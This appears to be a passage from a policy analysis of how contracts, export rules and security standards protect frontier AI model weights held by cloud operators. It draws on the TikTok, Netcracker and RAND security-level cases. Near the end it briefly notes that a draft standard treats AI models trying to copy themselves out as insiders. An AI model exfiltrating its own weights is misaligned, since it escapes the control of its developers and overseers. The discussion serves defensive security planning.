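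Some serial numbers will change for legitimate reasons, because technicians replace failed parts. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which technicians physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 50,000 would see about 55 replacements in a 90-day run. That is few enough for the operator to explain each one, so a new serial number with no repair ticket would be a warning sign.

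The inventory covers only what the developer's operating system can reach. The baseboard management controllers, which the operator uses to restart servers, are on a separate network. If an intruder on that network loads altered firmware onto a controller, the serial numbers stay the same, the GPUs still pass Nvidia's check, and training runs at its usual speed. If the developer queries the controller for its firmware version, the altered firmware supplies the answer, which can be false. The developer also can't see whether other customers' controllers are on the same network, or whose files share its storage drives.

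A developer could ask for a live copy of the management network's login records, or for permission to attach its own monitoring device. An operator whose customers share that network would have good reason to refuse the device, because it would also pick up traffic about the other customers. A separate network for each customer solves this but costs more. OpenAI can at least use its contractual right to test CoreWeave's systems, for example by trying to get from a rented server to another customer's controller. If the attempt failed, a better team might still have succeeded.

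### The agreement TikTok offered

TikTok made the fullest attempt to combine such terms into one package that an outsider could verify. Its owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and the US government feared that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users and influence what they watched. After long negotiations, TikTok submitted a draft national security agreement of about 90 pages in August 2022.

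Under the draft, a separate American subsidiary with its own staff would control US users' data, and the government would have to approve its directors. Oracle would host the data in its US cloud and monitor what went in and out. Oracle would also inspect the app's source code, build the app from the inspected code and deliver it to the app stores, so that nobody at ByteDance could substitute a different version. Independent auditors would report to the government, which could order TikTok to suspend the American service for certain violations. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion putting much of this into practice without a signed agreement.

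The government never signed the draft agreement. It explained why in court in 2024, after Congress had passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned. The source code ran to about two billion lines, and Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years, while ByteDance's engineers kept changing the code. Some data would still go to China under the draft's exceptions, and the American managers would stay in contact with ByteDance's leadership. The government said it had neither the resources nor the visibility to detect violations, and didn't trust ByteDance to comply without being monitored.

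TikTok answered that the government wouldn't have to monitor compliance itself, because Oracle and the auditors would do it with full access, and that the government's power to suspend the service gave ByteDance a strong reason to comply. The first argument has some merit, since few cloud customers have ever had a large technology company checking the code on their behalf. The power to suspend the service is less reassuring, because the government could use it only after learning of a violation, and officials doubted they would find out.

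Experience with the voluntary version supported the government's position. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing current and former employees, that managers sometimes told staff to share American users' data with ByteDance colleagues outside the approved channels, and that employees in China changed the recommendation algorithm so often that the people checking it struggled to keep up. The staff limits and code inspection were both already in place.

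On 6 December 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law and declined to second-guess the government's view that it couldn't monitor the agreement adequately. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, mainly because of the risk to users' data, and gave the government leeway in choosing a remedy. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that, as far as he could tell from the record, officials had good grounds for rejecting the alternatives. Both courts decided that the government was entitled to refuse the agreement, without testing whether it would have worked. Courts usually defer to the government on national security.

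An AI developer has less code to inspect than the US government had with TikTok, because it writes its own training code and has to worry only about the software underneath, which is much smaller than TikTok's two billion lines. But the operator keeps updating that software, as TikTok did, so an inspection is worth little unless the inspector also controls what gets installed. TikTok proposed to give Oracle that control. The main texts of the published CoreWeave contracts don't give the customer any similar control.

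The TikTok dispute ended in January 2026, when a new joint venture took over the security of the American app and its data. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent. Oracle remained the security partner and took a 15 per cent stake, so it now checks a company it partly owns.

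## What happens when a provider breaks one of these terms?

If a developer finds that its operator has broken a promise, it first has to show that the promise was binding. A clause in a signed contract binds the operator until both sides agree to change it. The operator's standard terms also bind it, but it can often change them on its own. A claim on a product page may have no legal force, even if it persuaded the developer to sign.

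### From sales page to contract

AWS publishes both its advertising and its contract terms for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, so anyone can compare them. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* claimed that only EU residents operate the service. Amazon's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud to be operated by EU citizens* went further, announcing that AWS would restrict operational control and access to EU citizens. The binding commitment is in a contract addendum, where AWS (2025) warrants that only a defined group of staff will operate the service.

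| Sales claim | Contract wording | What AWS could do without clearly breaking the contract |
|---|---|---|
| EU residents alone operate the cloud | Staff are "EU residents or EU citizens" and are in the EU while they work | Fly in an EU citizen who lives in New York |
| Only EU citizens will eventually operate it | No commitment | Keep employing non-citizens |
| The same staff rules cover access to data centres | The warranty covers services, support, computing infrastructure and control systems, but does not name access to buildings | Use guards who fall outside the definition |
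| Content and customer-created metadata stay in the EU | AWS may move them on the customer's instructions or under a binding government order | Hand files to a foreign court after its legal objections fail |

Few customers would worry about an EU citizen visiting from New York. The missing commitment on citizenship matters more. If a ministry chose AWS because of its plan to hire EU citizens, and AWS then dropped the plan, the ministry would have no clause to cite. It could not easily rely on the announcement either, because under section 6 the addendum replaces all earlier representations on the same subject. Changing a hiring plan is not fraud, but if AWS had lied about the plan, the ministry might still be able to sue, since many legal systems don't let a seller exclude liability for fraud.

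The addendum also protects an AI developer less than it protects a hospital. AWS must report security incidents without undue delay, but this duty is in an annex that covers only personal data. The annex would clearly apply to a stolen checkpoint only if the weights contained personal data, which European regulators consider possible for some models.

The addendum supplements the AWS Customer Agreement, which customers accept when they open an account. Section 10 lets AWS change that agreement by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the service. The addendum has no general amendment clause of its own, so it is unclear whether AWS could rewrite the staff warranty this way. A developer that objected to a change could hardly leave in the middle of a training run. AWS may also end the standard agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. A frontier developer would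 presumably negotiate its own agreement, which the addendum allows for.

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is a negotiated document that neither side can change alone, but it too excludes some assurances. Large companies often send suppliers a security questionnaire before they sign. Under section 13(e), CoreWeave's answers to such a questionnaire are not binding. If CoreWeave had written that it vets every technician, OpenAI could not enforce that as a term. CoreWeave does warrant in section 7(b) that it has not knowingly given inaccurate information about itself or its subcontractors, so a lie would be a breach, but an answer that was true when given and later became outdated probably would not be.

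### An unvetted technician

Suppose one of OpenAI's order forms allowed only vetted technicians into a server hall, and a CoreWeave subcontractor sent an unvetted one for three months. Under section 3(a), a material violation of an order form automatically counts as a material breach, which can justify termination. The section does not mention the security standards exhibit, so if the rule were there instead, OpenAI would also have to argue that the violation was serious enough to be a material breach.

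OpenAI might never hear about the technician. CoreWeave has to report security incidents, but someone its own subcontractor let in is not clearly an "unauthorized party", and perhaps nobody would know whether he read anything. If OpenAI became suspicious, section 4(c) would make CoreWeave primarily responsible for investigating its own systems. CoreWeave would have to cooperate and preserve evidence of any incident, and notifying OpenAI would not count as admitting fault.

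In a lawsuit, OpenAI could demand the door records and vetting files. Those would prove that the technician was in the hall, but not that he copied a checkpoint. OpenAI would need a network log, a recovered drive or the stolen model itself to prove the copying.

Before terminating, OpenAI must give CoreWeave written notice and time to cure the breach. The filing omits the number of days, and CoreWeave can get an extension if it has started fixing the problem and is using its best efforts. Here it could cure the breach in an afternoon by removing the technician. OpenAI would then probably lose its right to terminate, even if he had copied the weights in his first week, because the published text makes no exception for irreversible breaches. New York courts, which would hear the case, have sometimes excused a cure period when waiting would be pointless, but OpenAI would need evidence that the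 weights had been taken.

OpenAI also cannot pressure CoreWeave by withholding fees. Under Section 11(a), OpenAI can dispute an invoice in good faith but cannot deduct what it thinks CoreWeave owes it. If OpenAI stopped using 50,000 chips for 30 days while CoreWeave investigated, it would probably still owe the fees for those chips, which would be $72 million at $2 per chip-hour.

If OpenAI did terminate, section 10(e) would keep the service running for a transition period. This helps if OpenAI needs time to move, and it may ask for a shorter period. But until it leaves, its weights stay with an operator it no longer trusts.

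Moving the files over a fast link would take less than an hour, but finding another cluster could take a year or more, as Anthropic's wait for its Kentucky site shows. A developer that rents from several operators could move the run to a cluster it already has, but would have to interrupt the work there. Most developers would probably stay and threaten to end the contract to get better security.

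Money would be a poor remedy, because no payment can make copied weights secret again. CoreWeave's liability to OpenAI for breaking the security standards is capped at an undisclosed amount, but its liability for breaches of confidentiality has no cap. AWS's standard agreement limits damages to twelve months' fees and excludes the value of the customer's content.

### When a court would grant an injunction

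An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial if the customer is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side, and federal courts consider the public interest.

The loss of a model's secrecy is a good example of irreparable harm, but the customer has to show that a court order would still prevent some of it. In *Faiveley v. Wabtec*, a 2009 dispute over train brakes, the federal appeals court for New York said that a court may presume irreparable harm if the defendant is likely to spread a trade secret, but that money may be enough if the defendant only wants to profit from using it. A developer would therefore have a stronger case for an order against an operator about to pass a checkpoint to someone else than against one that had kept a copy to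 improve its own products.

A judge could fairly easily order CoreWeave to keep unvetted people out, hand over a drive or preserve its logs. Judges are more reluctant to order a company to run a complicated service well for years, because the court would have to supervise it. In many confidentiality agreements, both sides accept in advance that a leak would cause irreparable harm. This doesn't bind the judge, but it can help the customer get an order. The main text of OpenAI's contract has no such clause.

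An injunction may come too late to stop a fast breach. A court can issue an emergency order within hours or days, but a thief could copy a trillion-parameter model in under half an hour. Injunctions are better suited to slow breaches, such as an operator's refusal to wipe drives at the end of a contract. The customer also has to act promptly. If it spends four months looking for other chips before going to court, the judge may decide the matter wasn't urgent.

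US trade-secret law adds a stronger remedy. In extraordinary circumstances, a federal court can order officers to seize property without warning its holder, which could stop a known thief from destroying or moving a stolen drive. But the customer has to know roughly where the drive is, and no American court can recover a copy that has reached a foreign intelligence service.

### Russian programmers on a Pentagon contract

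Governments have more powerful ways to enforce staffing terms, as two American contractors learned while working for DISA, the Pentagon's IT agency. Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) and its subcontractor Netcracker, a Massachusetts software company, supplied software for managing the Defense Department's telecommunications network. The 2008 contracts required staff to be US citizens with security clearances, according to Defense One's *After exposing DISA data to Russia, contractor agrees to new security controls* (2017).

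John Kingsley, who was appointed in 2010 to run one of the firms involved, exposed the breach. According to his court complaint, as reported by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, he learned after his appointment that programmers in Russia were writing some of the code. He claimed that they worked for a third of what cleared Americans would cost. Kingsley said the board refused to let him discuss the matter with DISA, but he told an official there anyway on 10 January 2011. By his account, the company's lawyer then told the board that the official thought Kingsley was a "lunatic". Two months later he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep part of the money.

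The case settled in November 2015, after more than four and a half years. Netcracker agreed to pay $11.4 million and CSC $1.35 million, and Kingsley received $2,358,750, 18.5 per cent of the total. The government alleged that Netcracker had knowingly used uncleared employees from 2008 through 2013, according to the Department of Justice's *Netcracker Technology Corp. and Computer Sciences Corp. Agree to Settle*. If so, the practice continued for nearly three years after Kingsley told DISA about it.

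One reason is that the parties disagreed about what the staffing term meant. Netcracker believed it could employ foreigners abroad as long as they received nothing classified or sensitive, according to Nextgov's *Company That Used Russian Coders for Pentagon Project Strikes Deal* (2017). In July 2011, DISA and the two companies agreed to revised terms that allowed some foreign work. The government later found project code on a server in Moscow and decided that security had fallen to an unacceptable level. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on their liability. Kingsley also alleged that the Russians' code had brought viruses into the military network, which DISA would neither confirm nor deny.

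The settlement left Netcracker open to criminal charges. To end the criminal investigation, it signed a non-prosecution agreement in December 2017. The attached plan, the Department of Justice's *ENHANCED SECURITY PLAN FOR U.S.-BASED CUSTOMERS’ DOMESTIC COMMUNICATIONS INFRASTRUCTURE*, required Netcracker to keep the relevant servers in the United States and get a customer's written consent before accessing that customer's network from outside the customer's premises. Some foreign staff could still view sensitive personal data through a remote desktop that sent them only screen images. The plan is less strict than Nextgov's description of the agreement as a ban on accessing American customers' information from overseas.

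The plan gave the government much better evidence than the original contract had. Netcracker had to appoint a security director with a top-secret clearance, log access in enough detail for an auditor to spot unauthorised activity, and pay for an outside audit every year. Officials could visit its sites around the world, interview its staff and test its source code. Customers could inspect whatever Netcracker transferred out of their networks without asking or telling the company. This last right would be particularly useful to an AI developer, who could look for weights in an operator's outgoing traffic.

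These rights also covered Netcracker's private American customers, who did not have to negotiate for them. A private developer could not have obtained this agreement, because it cannot threaten an operator with prosecution or sue under the False Claims Act over its own money. Even the government obtained only modest penalties. The Center for Public Integrity put the contract at $22 million, so the two companies together paid about 58 per cent of its value, several years later.

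Other settlements have been of similar size. In May 2015 the cloud software company Global Computer Enterprises and its owner agreed to pay $9 million over allegations that the company had hidden its use of prohibited engineers, according to *IT Software Services Contractor and its President Agree to Pay $9 million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2015).

### Export conditions and the Gulf data centres

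The US government can also set security terms before it lets AI chips leave the country. The main test is in the Gulf, where the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the requirements, and US law generally keeps export licence details confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the licences limit who may enter the server halls.

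Licences now matter less in the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 Commerce let the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating there buy AI chips without one (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The November rule requires licences for the UAE again but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities (Holland & Knight). A buyer that needs no licence has no licence conditions to meet, so any staffing or security duties would have to come from the approval itself or from a separate agreement.

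The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User programme. Commerce created the programme in 2024 to give vetted foreign data centres standing permission to receive chips, in return for regular reports and on-site reviews. It would have been the closest thing to a public standard for securing American chips abroad.

The conditions that Commerce did publish in November concern a data centre's customers rather than its technicians. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's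 *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. A developer's contract could similarly treat an operator's refusal to produce its access records as a breach in itself.

The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS, is responsible for inspections, called end-use checks. It has long had only around a dozen officers posted abroad, and they usually depend on the host government's cooperation. The penalties are heavier than those in most contracts. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violations can lead to prison. It can also cut an operator off from American technology, which would hurt a company like G42 far more than paying damages.

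The United States might hesitate to use that power against an ally. Freifeld reports that the July notice praised the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran and cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Officials who value the relationship that highly might tolerate a staffing violation that put only a private company's model at risk. An AI developer that reported the violation could not make the government act on it.

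### How far a developer can rely on the contract

The best argument for relying on a contract is that operators want repeat business. Meta has committed to about $35 billion of capacity from CoreWeave, and CoreWeave would be foolish to risk that business by reading Meta's files. Criminal law also deters theft. Stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in a US prison, or fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. Good contract terms help a prosecution even if nobody sues over them, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it.

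These incentives affect the operator as a company, but a technician who takes a bribe doesn't share its interest in future orders, and a foreign intelligence officer may be safe from arrest. The operator's reputation suffers only if people find out, and the developer may prefer to keep quiet about a leak that would alarm its investors. Even after a public breach, the operator may lose little business if its customers can't easily replace it. In fiscal year 2014, while the investigation into the Russian programmers was under way, the Pentagon paid CSC $1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the amount of CSC's settlement.

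Contracts therefore protect a developer fairly well against decisions an operator makes openly, such as moving its servers or using a new subcontractor, but much less against secret breaches by individuals. A developer could make it more likely to hear about secret breaches by offering the operator's employees a reward for reporting them, as the False Claims Act did for Kingsley, and by having the operator promise not to punish employees who report.

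## Would these terms stop the theft of a frontier model?

Whether a contract protects a model depends on who is trying to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report based on interviews with 32 security and AI specialists, lists 38 routes to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection a developer would need to stop it.

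The specialists also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route against an average technology company with basic security. They gave amateurs and opportunistic hackers at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with bribery, capable crime groups 60 to 80 per cent, and the top state operations over 80 per cent. They judged that getting an agent hired was realistic only for states. These figures are rounded opinions, and success meant getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. The estimates still suggest that a serious thief would consider targeting an operator's technicians as well as its firewall.

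| Level | Attackers it should stop | Keys and hardware | Staff and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights | A standard cloud provider's guards |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Stronger encryption, with keys in a key management system | Authorised people only; logged visitors |
| SL3 | Crime groups and insiders | Weights and keys on machines that no other organisation uses | Background checks; regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
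| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | A separate room, confidential computing and a hardware limit on outgoing data | No one or two people can get in without further approval |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network; no way to recover a lost key | Armed guards; nobody works alone |

### What the levels demand of a rented site

An ordinary cloud data centre meets the physical requirements of SL2. SL3 requires exclusive hardware and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as RAND's example of AWS GovCloud. It also bars any third-party service from having access to the weights. A developer on bare metal could arguably comply by encrypting its checkpoints before they reach the operator's storage, but not if the operator's key service decrypted them.

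SL3 also requires the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to guard the data centre. If the developer's only contract is with the operator, the operator's lease would need to allow this.

RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet SL4's rules on isolating the weights, though a "more boutique service" might. The developer's hardware must have at least its own room. Confidential computing must also resist physical attack, and *TEE.fail* shows that some processors do not.

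Unlike the customer-held keys that cloud operators sell, the key at SL4 must be generated inside the chip's protected environment and never leave it, so even a bribed employee of the developer could not hand it over. This works for the case RAND describes, a chip that serves a finished model. In training, thousands of machines have to read the same checkpoint after a crash, so their protected environments would need a safe way to share keys.

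The limit on outgoing data may be SL4's most useful measure, and none of the four contract terms includes it. RAND suggests using cables or other hardware too slow to let out more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year. For a model of two terabytes, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second. At that rate, the theft that took 27 minutes over an ordinary fast link would take 20 years. A thief could cut that to five years by shrinking the weights to four bits each, and would still have a good model. RAND therefore advises setting the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller.

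RAND's specialists argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The objection seems weaker for training than for serving customers, because a training run takes in a lot of data but needs to send out very little until it ends.

### What others have added since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something a developer could build. It had around 40 members when its co-lead described it in a talk that May (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). Data centre operators and chip providers take part, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

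The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft isolates the developer's whole sensitive network from the outside world. That network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the model and every system that must read its weights, including the training cluster. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

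Each enclave must fit in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out training one model across several sites. A developer that split a training run between two operators' data centres would have to stop doing so or find a very different method.

The draft proposes five grades of staff vetting. Only people with the highest grade may enter the protected area unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Anyone else, including a vendor's technician, needs a continuous escort with that grade, and the developer must log what the visitor does. The clause doesn't require any test of the escort's technical skill, so the arrangement could have the same weakness as Microsoft's digital escorts.

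The draft copies the US government's background questionnaire and adds interviews with referees, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a determined state. They have not worked out how to screen people who are not US citizens, or how far California and Illinois law lets employers monitor staff.

Today's AI chips cannot do everything the draft calls for. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU to be able to shut out the rest of the server by itself. Chip makers have to build that in before they finalise a design, so a developer cannot get it by adding a clause at its next contract renewal.

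The US government has begun work on standards too. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their defences. The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to the law-firm note *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a workshop on the subject (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

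An SL3 standard could change contracts sooner than the SL5 draft, because an order form could cite it. The main text of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI currently cites general standards for cloud vendors. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends starting with current best practice and adding protection against states in later phases. It argues that a standard would also help companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a standard would have to cover threats including capable states and sophisticated insiders.

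RAND's later work shows that protecting the weights is only part of the problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better and proposes five security levels for protecting them. Some of these techniques fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a model for years would barely delay the theft of a technique. The main defence is to let few people know the whole technique, which depends much more on how the developer runs its research than on its contract with an operator.

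### Four terms against six threats

The table applies to a developer that holds the wrapping key and has encrypted everything it stores. The table leaves out remote attestation, which the developer would have to add separately.

| Threat | Keys | Staff limits | Location | Exclusive hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote hacker | Protect stored copies | Help a little | No help | Helps a little |
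| Another tenant | Protect stored copies | No help | No help | Strong on reserved servers |
| Operator's employee | Protect stored copies and removed drives | Help, but can't stop a vetted thief | No help | Little help |
| State with legal power over the operator | Protect stored copies | Help if staff are beyond that state's reach | Little help alone | No help |
| State with physical access | Protect machines that are switched off | Help against infiltration, not a raid | Determines which state can raid the site | Little help |
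| Developer's own staff or AI agents | No help unless two people must approve each release | No help | No help | No help |

Encryption stops a remote hacker from reading a stolen backup, but a hacker who takes over a training server can still read the weights. Staff limits reduce the number of operator accounts that the hacker could hijack. The data's location makes no difference to someone who can attack from anywhere. Exclusive hardware prevents attacks through a neighbouring customer's program, but the hacker may still be able to get in through a shared management network.

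Exclusive hardware works best against theft by another tenant, because it keeps other tenants off the developer's servers. If the developer still shares storage with another tenant, encryption with the developer's keys keeps its files unreadable to that tenant. Staff limits and data location don't affect what another tenant's program can do.

Encryption makes a drive useless to an operator's employee who steals it, but a technician who can tap a running server may not need the drive. Vetting lowers the chance of hiring a thief but can't stop someone with a clean record from taking a bribe later. Limits on data location don't help against an employee who already works where the data is. Exclusivity keeps out other customers but not the operator. Strangers may stand out more, though, at a site with only one customer.

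A state with legal power over the operator can order it to hand over files, but if the developer encrypted them, the state has to ask the developer for the key. The state might instead try to order the operator to install altered firmware on a running server. Either order would be harder to carry out if the operator's staff lived outside that state and could lawfully refuse. The data's location alone does little if the company that controls the data is within the state's legal reach, and exclusive hardware makes no difference to a court order.

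A state might gain physical access by sending police or recruiting a technician. In both cases, encryption keys protect a server that is switched off, but not one in use during a training run. Staff limits make recruitment harder but don't stop a raid. Location matters most against a raid because it determines whose police have authority over the building. Exclusive hardware could make an unexpected visitor easier to notice, but it can't keep out a government that arrives openly.

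The limits on the operator's staff don't apply to the developer's own people, who control its keys and work inside its exclusive servers. Keeping the data in one country doesn't stop them from copying it. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models as another kind of insider if they try to copy themselves out. An AI agent that writes or runs training code may already work where the weights are readable. The draft standard therefore moves experiments run by AI models outside the enclaves, but it does not yet include defences specific to misaligned models.

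### Which combinations matter

Customer-held keys are much more useful when combined with attestation and exclusive hardware. Together they protect against most of what a remote hacker could do through the operator's systems, provided the chips' reports are accurate and the developer's approved software has no serious flaw.

Staffing terms are still necessary because an attacker with physical access to a server can use *TEE.fail* against the hardware that protects the weights. Having two vetted technicians watch each other guards against this. Encryption by the developer, local staff and an operator with no parent company in the foreign court's country are useful in combination against that court's demand for the weights. A data residency term adds little to them.

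A limit on outgoing data helps against almost every theft over the network, even if nobody notices it and whoever is responsible, including the developer's own staff and AI agents. It can't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so it has to be combined with encrypted storage and physical checks. On rented bare metal, the operator usually controls the cables and switches, so the developer would have to order the limit from the operator. OpenAI, for example, could ask CoreWeave for one as a new feature.

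### How much protection is enough

AWS, with its Nitro System and the service terms that back it, comes closest to saying that contract terms and well-designed hardware are enough for most customers. The best argument for this view is that most thieves will never get into a server hall. If software and attested chips keep out everyone who attacks over a network, the few remaining attackers have to risk being caught in person.

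RAND's interviews give this view some support. The specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, and at least one thought the measures in SL3 would secure a model against any attacker. But the attackers this approach would not stop are the ones most likely to want a frontier model. A developer that relied on it would be well protected against criminals but could still lose its model to a foreign intelligence service that recruited a technician.

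Others argue that only sites designed and staffed for security can reach the top levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running finished models, with links that carry data in only one direction and mathematically verified rules for communication between parts of the site. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Their strongest argument is that shielded walls, new chip features and vetted staff take years to arrange, so a developer that waits for a serious threat will be too late to get them.

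This position fits the evidence on physical attacks better, but a specially built site might still fail. Some of RAND's specialists believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A developer can also move in this direction without reaching SL5, as Anthropic may do at its leased Kentucky site.

The third position concerns the burden of strong security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. They leave each organisation to decide whether protecting an insight justifies these measures. In the 2024 interviews, the most controversial measures were those that hurt productivity and collaboration. Some specialists wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered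 so low a limit unnecessary or impractical.

The effect on research could be considerable. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give users full access to the weights, which even SL3 forbids. Technicians would also be scarcer. If every repair needs two people with the highest grade of vetting, an operator needs twice as many for each shift, from a group that vetting has already shrunk.

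Delays can also be expensive. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights need a review period of around 24 hours. If a fault in that code stopped a run on 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, waiting for the review would cost about $2.4 million.

Much of this burden falls on research that needs direct access to the weights. A large training run needs relatively few people once it has started, and the building can be closed to everyone else. A developer could reasonably put its strictest limits on the training site first, while it works out how researchers can study the model without being able to copy it.

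### What developers and lawmakers require

The leading developers' published safety policies contain few details about rented machines. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) ties its security recommendations to RAND's scale. It recommends protection at about SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It therefore indirectly includes RAND's measures on keys and guards, but it does not set terms for another company's technicians. This omission matters less for Google, which owns many of the data centres it uses.

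Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced, dealt with third parties more directly by requiring Anthropic to document how its models would receive the required protection even in a partner's environment. The standard for its more dangerous models required protection against criminals and corporate spies, but not against the most sophisticated insiders or against states that specifically targeted the company. The policy listed encryption among the expected measures but did not specify who should hold the keys.

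OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models with dangerous capabilities. Its controls include layered defences, minimal access rights and outside audits. Like Anthropic's policy, it sets no rule on vetting an operator's technicians or on who holds the encryption keys at a rented site.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes such policies enforceable. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law sets no minimum level of protection and mentions neither encryption keys nor operators' staff. It requires developers to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign state could steal a model without the developer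 having to report it under that provision.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes much further. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for strong encryption of unreleased weights with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip), confidential computing where appropriate, and limits on who may enter data centres. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same security goals.

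The code also comes closest to covering operators' staff. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. A cloud operator's technician could fit that description, although the code does not mention operators by name. It is similarly unclear how the code's rule on keys applies to a rented server, where the security chip belongs to the operator.

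Signatories must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. If a cloud operator is slow to tell the developer about an intruder, the AI Office will also learn of the breach late, even if the developer meets its deadline.
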